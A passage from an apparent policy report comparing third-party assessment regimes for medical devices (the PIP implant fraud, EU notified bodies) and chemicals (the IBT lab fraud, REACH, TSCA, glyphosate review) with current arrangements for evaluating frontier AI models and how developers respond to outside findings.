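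Purchase records might have exposed PIP's fraud. For example, a factory that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 8 tonnes of the approved gel, the other 22 tonnes must be something else. PIP could have forged invoices too, but they would have had to match its supplier's records. A laboratory test of a few implants taken from a hospital shelf would have been harder to cheat.

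After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French health inspectors went to the factory in March 2010 and found the industrial silicone. PIP soon became insolvent, and a court later sent Mas to prison for fraud. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A British expert review in 2012 concluded that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no sign that the gel was poisonous.

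The FDA inspected PIP in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and sent it a warning letter listing at least 11 manufacturing faults. That inspection concerned a different product and did not uncover the silicone fraud, so it does not prove that a public inspector would have caught it.

PIP deceived TÜV, and nobody has shown that TÜV knowingly passed bad implants. The case is therefore better evidence of shallow inspection than of deliberate leniency. The two may be related, since a certifier that made unannounced visits when its rivals did not would have irritated its clients and cost them more.

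### What a certifier owes to patients

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records (*Judgment in Case C-219/15*, 2017). But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The judges also held that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the devices, even though the manufacturer pays it. They left each country to decide when patients can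 claim damages.

Under this ruling, certifiers had to act on warning signs but had no general duty to carry out the checks most likely to reveal them. This gave them an incentive to look less closely, because they would then have fewer duties.

National courts then disagreed. Schmitt lost her case in June 2017. But in 2020 the same German court accepted in another PIP case that patients can in principle sue a notified body that breaks its duties. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had already held TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that decision, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. Many of the women were still waiting to learn what compensation they would get eleven years after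 the fraud was discovered.

A 2017 EU regulation, which took effect in 2021, requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. A fraud like PIP's could still last several years, but the company could no longer prepare for every visit.

### Certifiers that never refuse

Manufacturers that can choose their certifier may choose the most lenient one. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant that closely resembled a recalled one. They found a notified body in Slovakia that was ready to approve it.

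Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues (2025) asked 40 notified bodies about their certification of implants and other high-risk devices between 2012 and 2021 (*Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification*). Only 13 replied, and 11 of those gave figures. These 11 had issued about 2,600 certificates and refused 327 applications, or roughly one in nine. One body estimated that it had issued 1,000 certificates and refused 200 applications, while another had issued 563 and refused none.

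Chance cannot explain a gap that large. The body with no refusals may have been lenient, but it may also have had better applicants or let weak ones withdraw before a formal refusal. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, because the certificates were not public.

Encouragingly, one of the 13 also certified three new kinds of implant on condition that the manufacturers ran follow-up studies and reported every three months. It later cancelled one of those certificates because of what the study found.

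Researchers have had little success in getting the evidence behind device approvals. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* (2012) reports that researchers contacted the manufacturers of 192 devices that were the subject of British safety alerts to ask which body had approved each one and on what clinical data. Four manufacturers supplied the information.

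### Devices approved first in Europe

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) made the best-known attempt to measure the results of the European system, in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. They identified 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and looked for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
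|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| With a safety alert or recall | 62 | 11 |
| Share | 27% | 14% |

Hwang and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 2.9 after adjusting for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size. At any given time, then, a device approved first in Europe was nearly three times as likely to have an alert or recall. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

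The study cannot show that private certifiers are worse than a public agency, because even the devices approved first in the United States had passed the European system. All 309 devices had a CE mark. The study therefore compares devices that already had FDA approval when they reached Europe with devices that did not. Of the 232 approved first in the EU, 103 had no American approval.

For high-risk devices, American law required evidence of effectiveness, while European law at the time put more weight on whether a device was safe and performed as its manufacturer intended. A public agency applying the European standard might therefore have approved the same devices. Manufacturers may also have taken their riskier ideas to Europe first, and the adjustments could only partly allow for this.

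Recalls are an imperfect measure of review quality. In the United States, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices approved through the FDA's strictest route had 2.7 times the recall hazard of those cleared through an easier one. The strictest route covers devices that are dangerous when they fail, which presumably explains the difference.

Early approval must also have helped some patients. For new devices that needed the FDA's strictest review, the median gap between European and American approval was about three years, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. But Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors tend to use a new device sparingly until trial results appear, which would reduce both the benefits and the harm of early approval. Only 37 of the 75 major innovations in the study had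 published results from their main trial.

### Stricter rules and longer queues

The 2017 regulation required more clinical evidence from manufacturers and more expertise from notified bodies, and each body had to be designated again. As many as 80 notified bodies had once been designated under the old directive, according to AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*. By 2020, only 18 had qualified under the new rules.

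*Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the notified bodies' trade association Team-NB, gives running totals of applications and certificates. These cover only Team-NB's members, which issue about four-fifths of all certificates.

| Year | Designated bodies in the EU | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
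| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

The gap between the last two columns more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2022, and many manufacturers faced losing the right to sell devices that hospitals relied on. The gap is somewhat larger than the queue, because manufacturers withdraw some applications and others concern changes to existing certificates.

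The EU responded by extending the deadlines. Certificates issued under the old directive were due to expire by May 2024. Manufacturers that have applied for a new certificate now have until the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. Some implants can therefore stay on sale for ten years after legislators decided that the rules they were approved under were too weak.

The reform was partly meant to reduce the number of notified bodies, since some of those that disappeared were probably not good enough. The mistake was to raise the standard for these certifiers at about the same time as requiring them to reassess thousands of existing devices.

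Manufacturers, as well as certifiers, caused delays. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises figures from August 2025. When a manufacturer needed both its quality system and its product certified, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months and 29% took 19 to 24 months. On average, the manufacturer had the file for 58% of the time. Stange and Julian cite a survey in which three-quarters of notified bodies said the applications they received were half complete at best.

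The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) has the latest figures for all 52 notified bodies. By the end of February 2026, manufacturers had filed 31,902 applications, and notified bodies had issued 18,010 certificates and refused 989 applications. Few of those refusals seem to have been judgments about safety. According to IPN's summary, 39% were for incomplete applications and another 26% were for devices the notified body was not qualified to assess.

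The shortage may be ending. In *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026), notified bodies reported cutting staff in 2025 because they had less work. But the 2027 deadline is likely to bring another rush.

### The reform now before the European Parliament

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Its evaluation had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). The Commission expects the changes to save €3.3 billion a year, mostly in administrative costs.

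The EU's 2025 proposal would end the five-year limit on certificates and set time limits for notified bodies' assessments (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025). Manufacturers would welcome more predictable timing. But the FDA's record with drugs suggests that reviewers may rush to meet a deadline, and notified bodies have a further incentive to rush because they want to keep their clients.

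The proposal would also largely abolish unannounced audits, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV companies. The association has a commercial interest in opposing this, since its members sell audits. One member, TÜV Rheinland, successfully argued in the Schmitt case that it had no duty to make surprise visits. The objection is still a good one, because PIP hid its silicone when it knew that auditors were coming, and a surprise visit every five years is a small burden for a company that makes implants.

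Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The position largely keeps the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote later that month, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported. Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a final law.

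### Accredited reviewers in the United States

The United States also lets private organisations review some devices, but the FDA makes the final decision. Congress created the scheme in 1997 to speed up reviews under section 510(k), the route for devices that closely resemble one already on sale. The FDA accredits the reviewers and excludes the riskiest devices from the scheme.

A manufacturer picks an accredited reviewer and pays it directly. The reviewer examines the application and sends the file to the FDA with a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to clear the device or refuse. According to the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status*, the agency also publishes figures on reviewers that have completed at least five applications, including how long decisions take and how often the FDA has to put an application on hold.

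The manufacturer still chooses and pays the reviewer, but it gains much less from a lenient reviewer than from a lenient notified body. A favourable recommendation does not let it sell the device, and a careless one may only delay the FDA's decision. This weakens a premise of Weil's argument about competition between AI verifiers, that a lenient certificate is worth as much as a strict one.

For years FDA staff routinely repeated much of the outside reviewers' work, so manufacturers had little reason to pay for an outside review, and most still apply directly to the FDA. In 2017 the agency agreed to train and audit the reviewers so that it could stop routinely repeating their work. This change should make the scheme faster, but it also makes the FDA rely more on the judgement of reviewers whom manufacturers pay.

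In Japan, private bodies certify low-risk devices and a public agency approves riskier ones. In the EU, a notified body makes the decision even for high-risk devices such as pacemakers.

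## Company-run safety tests of chemicals

Chemical companies, like drug companies, produce most of the safety evidence on their own products. They usually hire a contract laboratory to give the chemical to rats or mice, sometimes for two years, and look for tumours, birth defects and other harm. A regulator then reads the results. In the 1970s American regulators discovered that the country's largest laboratory of this kind had made up many of its results.

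### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, did 35% to 40% of all toxicology testing in the United States, according to Cook's *Good Laboratory Practice versus CLIA*. Its clients made pesticides, drugs and household products. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an investigator at the FDA, thought one of IBT's drug studies looked unrealistic and went to see the raw data. The records repeatedly used the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", which meant that an animal's body was too badly decomposed to examine.

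IBT's staff had replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. A laboratory assistant later testified that his manager had invented body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats.

Cook reports that the FDA audited 867 IBT studies and found 618 (71%) invalid. The figures for pesticides are worse but less consistent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, reportedly concluded in 1983 that only 16% of IBT's tests were valid. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reported that 801 tests on one group of 140 chemicals were invalid, apparently all the tests on that group.

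EPA reviewers checked whether the raw data supported the final report, but the agency also treated a study as invalid if the company that had submitted it chose not to audit it. An invalid study was therefore not necessarily fake, and some may have been sound studies that companies preferred to replace.

In October 1983 a federal court convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government. One of them, Paul Wright, had worked for the chemical company Monsanto before and after his time at IBT. Documents released in later lawsuits show that in 1975 Monsanto asked IBT to change a draft that described one of Monsanto's chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic". The final wording was "does not appear to be carcinogenic". Monsanto defended Wright until his conviction, and other clients said they had submitted IBT's data in good faith. Some of them were probably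 victims, since a company gains little from a forged test if it later has to withdraw the product.

Most of the pesticides stayed on sale while their makers repeated the tests. In July 1983 EPA gave the makers of 34 pesticides 90 days to supply the missing data or promise to do so. Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005) acknowledges that some of the invalid studies were on its weedkiller Roundup, and says the company repeated them all. Replacing a two-year rat study takes well over two years, so farmers kept using products whose safety nobody had properly tested.

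### What Good Laboratory Practice checks

The FDA responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which took effect in 1979. EPA (1983) adopted similar rules for pesticides and industrial chemicals less than two weeks after the IBT verdicts, and other countries adopted their own versions.

The rules require a laboratory to name one person responsible for each study, write a protocol before starting and keep all the raw data. Staff must record results promptly in permanent ink, and sign, date and explain any correction without hiding the original entry. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, checks their work. Government inspectors can arrive without warning.

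These rules would have made it much harder for IBT to cheat. An inspector could have picked one rat from the final report and asked for its weight record, which would have been missing unless somebody had forged it in advance, along with hundreds of others.

That works only if inspectors visit the laboratories. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that EPA inspected between 51 and 80 pesticide laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013, out of an estimated 1,400. At that rate, EPA would inspect the average laboratory once every 18 to 27 years. GAO also found that EPA had incomplete information for choosing which laboratories to visit and did not share its plans properly with the FDA. It recommended that EPA consider charging laboratories for inspections. The pollution auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, knew that someone would repeat a fifth of their readings.

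A perfectly documented experiment can still be useless. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) point out that the rules don't specify how well a study must be designed or how sensitive its tests must be. Their example is bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics and can linings that imitates the hormone oestrogen. American and European regulators had called it safe based largely on two industry-funded studies that followed the rules, and had given much less weight to hundreds of academic studies that did not.

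One earlier industry study used a strain of rat that hardly reacts to oestrogen. The rats needed at least 50 micrograms of a synthetic oestrogen per kilogram of body weight each day to show the relevant effects, more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill, so finding no effect from a low dose of BPA in them is not very informative. In two other studies, the researchers gave some animals a drug known to act like oestrogen, to confirm that the experiments could detect such effects. Neither experiment detected any effects from the drug, which normally means the experiment has failed.

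*Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009), a reply from industry associations, argues that regulators need raw records they can review independently, which academic studies often lack. *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making* adds that academics also have biases, because their funding depends on what they find. Both points are fair, because a regulator cannot check a published average without the data behind it, and journals favor surprising results.

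Scientists and regulators continued to disagree about BPA. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut the daily intake it considers safe by a factor of 20,000, relying heavily on academic research, and the EU then banned BPA from most food packaging. But a large study by US government scientists, which followed Good Laboratory Practice, had found few effects at low doses. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) also considered EFSA's new limit far too strict. Neither industry funding nor record-keeping can therefore explain the whole disagreement.

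International guidelines give regulators some protection against bad designs by fixing the number of animals, the length of exposure and the organs to examine in most standard tests. A chemical company therefore has less freedom than a drug company to design a trial that makes its product look good. But guidelines change slowly, so a company can follow one exactly and still miss a kind of harm that scientists discovered after the guideline was written.

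### REACH: no data, no market

Since 2007 the EU's REACH regulation has made companies responsible for testing their chemicals. Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it. Larger quantities require more tests, and from ten tonnes a year the company must also write its own safety assessment.

ECHA first checks that the file is complete, which mostly means that the company has supplied something under every required heading. It then issues a registration number and the company can sell the chemical. For a minority of files, ECHA later carries out a compliance check, which examines whether the contents are good enough:

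1. ECHA chooses a file, usually one that seems to have gaps.
2. It drafts a decision that lists the missing data, and the company and the member states can comment.
3. The company gets a deadline, which can be years away if it has to run a long animal study.
4. ECHA examines the new data. If they are still inadequate, it refers the case to a member state, which can impose penalties.

The chemical normally stays on the market throughout.

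The law originally required ECHA to check 5% of files, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2019. By the end of 2023, ECHA had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21% of full registrations, according to JD Supra (2024). For chemicals sold at 100 tonnes or more a year, the share was about 30%.

Most of the files that ECHA examines are inadequate. According to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017), ECHA made 183 new checks in 2016 and sent 168 requests for missing information. Because ECHA looks for inadequate files to check, these figures don't show how common such files are overall. The BfR provided a better estimate in 2015, when it screened about 1,800 files on high-volume chemicals without picking out suspicious ones. It found that 58% failed at least one of the requirements it examined.

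Companies seldom leave a heading blank. More often, they argue that a test is unnecessary or use results from a similar chemical instead, which is called read-across. Read-across is often sensible and reduces animal testing, but the company has to show that the two chemicals behave alike, and many companies do not.

The penalty for a poor file is also weak, because a company that gets caught usually just has to do the study it left out. Suppose a study of effects on reproduction would cost €600,000, and a company omits it with a thin excuse. If ECHA has a one in five chance of checking the file, the expected cost of omitting the study is €120,000. A member state would have to add a fine of more than €2.4 million to make doing the study at once the cheaper choice. The real odds are less favourable to the company, since ECHA aims its checks at weak files, but delay can still be profitable.

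Follow-up is slow too. In 2024 ECHA finished examining the responses for 241 substances. Companies had supplied what ECHA asked for in about 70% of cases, and ECHA referred the other 30% to member states, according to JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*.

ECHA's latest five-year report, published in 2026, describes both progress and problems. EU Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports* notes that files have improved but many substances still await full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) lists further problems, including weak data, companies that do not update their files, and overworked scientific committees.

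The European Commission has been planning a reform for years. Ideas under discussion in 2025 included making registrations expire after ten years and making them easier to revoke. Either change would let ECHA put more pressure on companies to supply missing tests than it can by sending letters. The Commission's scrutiny board objected to the supporting analysis that autumn, which delayed the proposal.

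### The original American law

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rather than on companies. About 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without new tests. To make a company test one, EPA generally had to show that existing data were insufficient and that either the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or people were exposed to large amounts of it. EPA then had to issue a formal regulation, which could take years and end up in court.

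EPA needed evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would provide such evidence. This put companies that had never looked for harm in a stronger position than those that had looked and found some. In the law's first three decades, EPA required tests on only about 200 chemicals.

A company had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but did not have to test it first. Only about 15% of notices contained any health or safety test data. EPA's scientists had to predict toxicity from the chemical's structure. If EPA did not act within the 90 days, the company could go ahead.

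EPA also made limited use of its powers. GAO (1984) found that until 1982 the agency had no comprehensive strategy for reviewing chemicals already on the market. The programme's 1984 budget was a third lower than its 1981 budget, and EPA put work with legal deadlines, such as the 90-day reviews, ahead of reviewing existing chemicals, which had no such deadline.

In 1998 EPA began a voluntary programme inviting manufacturers to publish basic hazard data on chemicals produced or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. EPA had found that only 7% of these chemicals had a full set of basic data and that 43% had none. EDF, an environmental group, regarded the programme as a tacit admission that EPA had little power to compel testing. The programme produced a lot of information, but a company with a worrying chemical could decline to take part.

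### What changed in 2016

Congress rewrote the law in 2016, with support from industry and environmental groups. EPA can now order tests without issuing a regulation. It must reach a decision on every new chemical before a company can sell it, whereas previously a company could go ahead if EPA did not respond. It must also keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority existing chemicals under way and finish each within three and a half years.

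The 2016 law shifted much of the burden of proof for new chemicals to companies but left most of the work with EPA, whose staff assess every new chemical and every high-priority existing one. Under REACH, companies write the safety assessments and the EU's chemicals agency checks some of them. EPA's approach ought to make assessments more independent, but any staff shortage delays them.

EPA soon fell behind on its reviews. It missed the deadline for all of the first 20 high-priority chemicals it selected under the new system. In May 2025 it reported that more than 504 new chemicals had been under review for longer than the law allows, and it moved scientists from its research office to help with the backlog. Companies complain, with some justification, that these delays keep newer and sometimes safer chemicals off the market while old ones remain on it.

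Pressure to clear a queue of reviews can affect the assessments. Several EPA scientists complained that managers had interfered with their reviews of new chemicals. PEER's *Updates on Investigations into EPA's New Chemicals Program* reports that the agency's inspector general confirmed in 2024 that EPA had retaliated against some of them. PEER represents these scientists, so it is not a neutral source. Retaliation does not prove that the assessments they objected to were wrong, but reviewers who have seen colleagues punished for reporting hazards are less likely to report hazards themselves.

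EPA proposed in September 2025 to narrow its evaluations of existing chemicals, partly by taking more account of workers' protective equipment. This could speed up the work, but the results would depend on whether workers wear the equipment. The 2016 law let EPA collect fees from industry only until June 2026, so EPA, like the FDA, depends on Congress to renew part of its income.

### Pesticides: the regulator writes, the company supplies

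The EU has a third arrangement for pesticides. A company must prove that an active ingredient is safe before the EU approves it, and the first approval usually lasts ten years. The company submits its studies together with a review of published research. One member state, called the rapporteur, drafts the risk assessment. EFSA and the other member states review the draft, and the Commission and member states then decide whether to approve the ingredient.

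| | REACH | US law before 2016 | EU pesticides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the tests | The company | The company, if EPA could justify asking | The company |
| Who writes the main risk assessment | The company | EPA, where there was one | A member state |
| What missing data meant | No registration, if ECHA noticed | The chemical could usually be sold | No approval, in principle |
| Share that officials examined closely | About a fifth of files | Few existing chemicals | Every active ingredient |

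The pesticide system is the most thorough of the three. This thoroughness is feasible because the EU has only a few hundred approved active ingredients, compared with more than 20,000 chemicals registered under REACH. The system's weakness is that the rapporteur starts from a file of many thousands of pages in which the company has already described and interpreted every study.

### The copied text on glyphosate

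Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, showed how much this can matter. Germany was the rapporteur when the EU reviewed it in the 2010s, and the BfR assessed the health risks. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November EFSA, building on the BfR's draft, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer.

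Members of the European Parliament commissioned Stefan Weber, a specialist in detecting plagiarism, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, of the environmental group Global 2000, to compare the BfR's draft with the companies' application. The two published their comparison in January 2019 and classed about half of the text in the chapters on published health research as plagiarised. This included a passage that appeared to be the BfR's explanation of its own method for judging studies, but the applicants had written it.

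The BfR rejected the accusation. It said assessors normally reproduce an applicant's description of a study once they have checked it and agree with it. It also said that it had examined the original studies itself and added its own comments. EFSA also defended the practice.

The BfR has a good argument for copying plain descriptions, since nobody benefits from rewording the fact that a study used 50 rats per group. The argument is much weaker for judgements, such as whether a study that found cancer is reliable enough to count. When an official report calls a study unreliable, readers need to know whether a regulator or a manufacturer reached that view. The copied account of the method is the hardest part to defend, because the BfR described its own work in words taken from the companies it was assessing.

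The conclusion may still have been right. ECHA's experts and several regulators outside Europe also decided that the evidence did not justify calling glyphosate a carcinogen. But they relied on many of the same company studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. In 2023, after four other member states had replaced Germany as rapporteur, the EU renewed glyphosate's approval until December 2033.

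Relying only on published research would not have solved the problem either. In 2025 a journal retracted a much-cited review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, partly because Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write it without being credited.

### The 2019 rules on studies

More than a million Europeans signed a petition calling for a ban on glyphosate and for public authorities, not companies, to commission the studies used to approve pesticides. Companies still choose and pay the laboratories, but an EU regulation adopted in 2019 and effective from March 2021 makes it harder for them to hide what the laboratories find. It covers pesticides and other products that EFSA assesses, such as food additives and genetically modified crops.

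**Registering studies in advance.** A company must tell EFSA about each study it commissions for an application before the study starts. Laboratories in the EU must also report the study, so a company would need the laboratory's help to conceal it. If the company later leaves out a registered study, or includes an unregistered one, without a good reason, its application is invalid. It can reapply with the missing results but faces a six-month delay.

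A 2023 paper by Axel Mie and Christina Rudén suggests that registration was badly needed. It looked at 35 studies of whether pesticides harm the developing brain, and found that companies had given all of them to the American regulator but had not given nine of them to the EU. Registration should catch such omissions for new studies. However, laboratories outside Europe generally have no duty to report, and a company might not register a study that it never intends to submit in the EU.

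EFSA must publish the studies behind an application early in its assessment, except for a few kinds of confidential information, such as details of manufacturing processes. Outsiders can then comment, point to research that the company missed, and compare a regulator's draft with the company's file while there is still time to object. Before this rule, campaigners had to go to court to see the cancer studies on glyphosate, and they won only in March 2019, more than three years after EFSA had published its conclusion.

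In cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a verification study, funded by the EU budget, to check the evidence. EFSA could choose a different design for the new study, so it could reveal that a well-documented study had used insensitive animals or addressed the wrong question, which Good Laboratory Practice cannot do. But the law reserves verification studies for exceptional circumstances, EFSA cannot start one by itself, and a two-year animal study would take up much of the time before a decision is due.

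In a joint letter to EFSA, campaign groups and ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry's role in testing, argued that governments should have set up an independent testing system after IBT instead of settling for better paperwork. Companies could still pay for the tests under such a system, but laboratories would no longer have a reason to please them. The system would also need laboratories for thousands of studies, and many of the suitable ones already work for the chemical industry.

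## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

The table sets the four AI arrangements beside the six older ones, each in its most recent form.

| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Access to raw evidence | What the public sees | Who can stop the product | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Mostly donors | Broad at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Redacted reports | Only the developer | Nobody |
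| Government AI institutes | Government, if the developer cooperates | Taxpayers | The model, by agreement (by right in the EU) | Reports in Britain, few in the US | Nobody in Britain or the US, the Commission in the EU | Ministers and legislators |
| Illinois audits | Developer | Developer | Yes, possibly only on the premises | Redacted reports | Nobody (fines only) | Nobody |
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Developer | Developer | Yes, and officials can demand it | Reports with redactions that officials can review | Secretary of Commerce | Government, which can revoke licences |
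| Gujarat's pollution auditors | Regulator, by lot | Factory, at a fixed rate | Their own measurements | Nothing | Regulator | Regulator, mostly on paper |
| Credit raters and company auditors | Client | Client | The client's records | Ratings and audit opinions | Nobody | SEC for raters' procedures, PCAOB for auditors' work |
| Bank examiners | Government | Largely banks, through compulsory charges | Everything | Very little until a bank fails | Government | Other officials, usually afterwards |
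| FDA drug review | FDA | Mostly companies, through compulsory fees | Every patient's data | Reviews and refusal letters | FDA | Congress and outside advisers, occasionally |
| EU device certifiers | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Technical files, factory visits and samples | Very little | The certifier, or a national authority later | National authorities |
| EU chemical registration | Company, which hires the laboratory | Company | The laboratory's own results | Part of each file | ECHA or a member state, but seldom | Laboratory inspectors, and ECHA for about a fifth of files |

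Companies pay all or most of the cost in eight of the ten rows, so industry funding is normal. Some companies, such as pacemaker manufacturers, can switch to a different assessor, but others, such as drug companies, cannot. A trial in Gujarat took this choice away from factories, and false passes fell by about 80%, though the trial also changed several other things.

The two exceptions are both in AI. The developer still decides whether to let these assessors in and can change the terms later, whereas a bank cannot redefine what its examiners may see. This limits their independence, even though they look like the most independent assessors in the table on payment alone, since donors fund most embedded evaluators and taxpayers fund the government institutes. OpenAI presents its four agreements with assessors as fulfilling the White House accord, but Mowshowitz points out that it did so without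 mentioning Altman's earlier and much stronger promise of employee-like access.

In AI, the assessors with the best access have the least power. METR has probably seen more of Anthropic's internal work than any regulator, but it cannot block a model's release. The European Commission can withdraw a model, but probably cannot demand to see it before it goes on the market. Bank examiners and the FDA have both access and power, although the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank did not act in time.

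Almost nobody checks AI assessors. Inspections of auditors seem to have improved company audits even though the client still pays the auditor, so the lack of checks on AI assessors may matter as much as who pays them.

### Which audits governments keep for themselves

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for a pattern in nine audit systems. Eight are American and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, credit ratings, company accounts, and computer security at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms. For each system, the researchers recorded who designs the audit, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who checks the auditor.

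They then scored each industry's "criticality", which combines the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies did more of the work where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies take part in every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

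The scores are rough. The researchers measured uncertainty partly by the length of an industry's technical standards. They measured the harm that medical software could do using a national risk register's entry for accidents involving dangerous goods. With nine cases and measures like these, different choices could easily change the ranking.

Stein and colleagues use the pattern to divide up AI audits. Public bodies, or specialists they appoint, would run the tests that concern critical risks, need deep access to a model or involve dangerous information. Private auditors under public supervision would check how a company is governed, most of its security, and its models' scores on standard tests. Current practice is close to this. The British institute runs hacking tests that involve secret information, and Illinois leaves compliance checks to private firms, though without public supervision.

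The researchers also estimated how many public staff AI audits would need. They divided the number of officials who work on audits in an industry by its revenue, then scaled the result to American generative AI, which they valued at $25 billion in 2024.

| Industry | Public staff on audits | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | About 40 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
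| Aviation | About 1,800 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | 2 | Almost none | Under 30 |

One estimate is that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI is as critical as aviation or nuclear power. A second estimate, built up from individual tasks, also implies a large workforce. It assumes that each of four kinds of in-depth test would take 10 to 100 people a month, for a total of 40 to 400 person-months per model.

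The estimate of hundreds of examiners is plausible, but the method is weak. Revenue is a poor guide, as the researchers admit, because a developer that sells twice as much of the same model does not need twice as many examiners. The row for company accounts also counts two posts at the SEC and leaves out the PCAOB.

Stein and colleagues also warn that they did not measure whether any of these audits work. They assumed that an audit system is effective when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Their pattern therefore shows where governments have chosen to do the audits themselves, but it cannot show that this choice made aircraft safer or that private auditors would have done worse.

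### What developers do with the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, comes closer to measuring results by following what happened after outside assessors found something wrong. It covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

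Most findings did not need a response. The researchers kept 211 that reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer and could count as a safety hazard under developers' own published policies. Of these, 179 met the criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a concrete measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, described it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

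That is a demanding definition, and a company could behave well and still not meet it. It might fix a flaw without announcing it, because an announcement could help attackers who still have access to an older version. It might have found the same flaw itself and not credited anyone else, or replaced the model before the report came out. Some responses do happen in private, since British and American testers have found problems that developers fixed before release.

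But the result would be reassuring only if companies had privately dealt with many of the 154 findings. If they had dealt with half, 77 would remain, or 43% of all the significant findings. Outsiders cannot tell whether half is too high or too low an estimate. Even a public announcement would not show that a company had dealt with a finding, because it can announce a safeguard that does not work.

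Governments did not do much with the findings. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211, and binding action in only one case.

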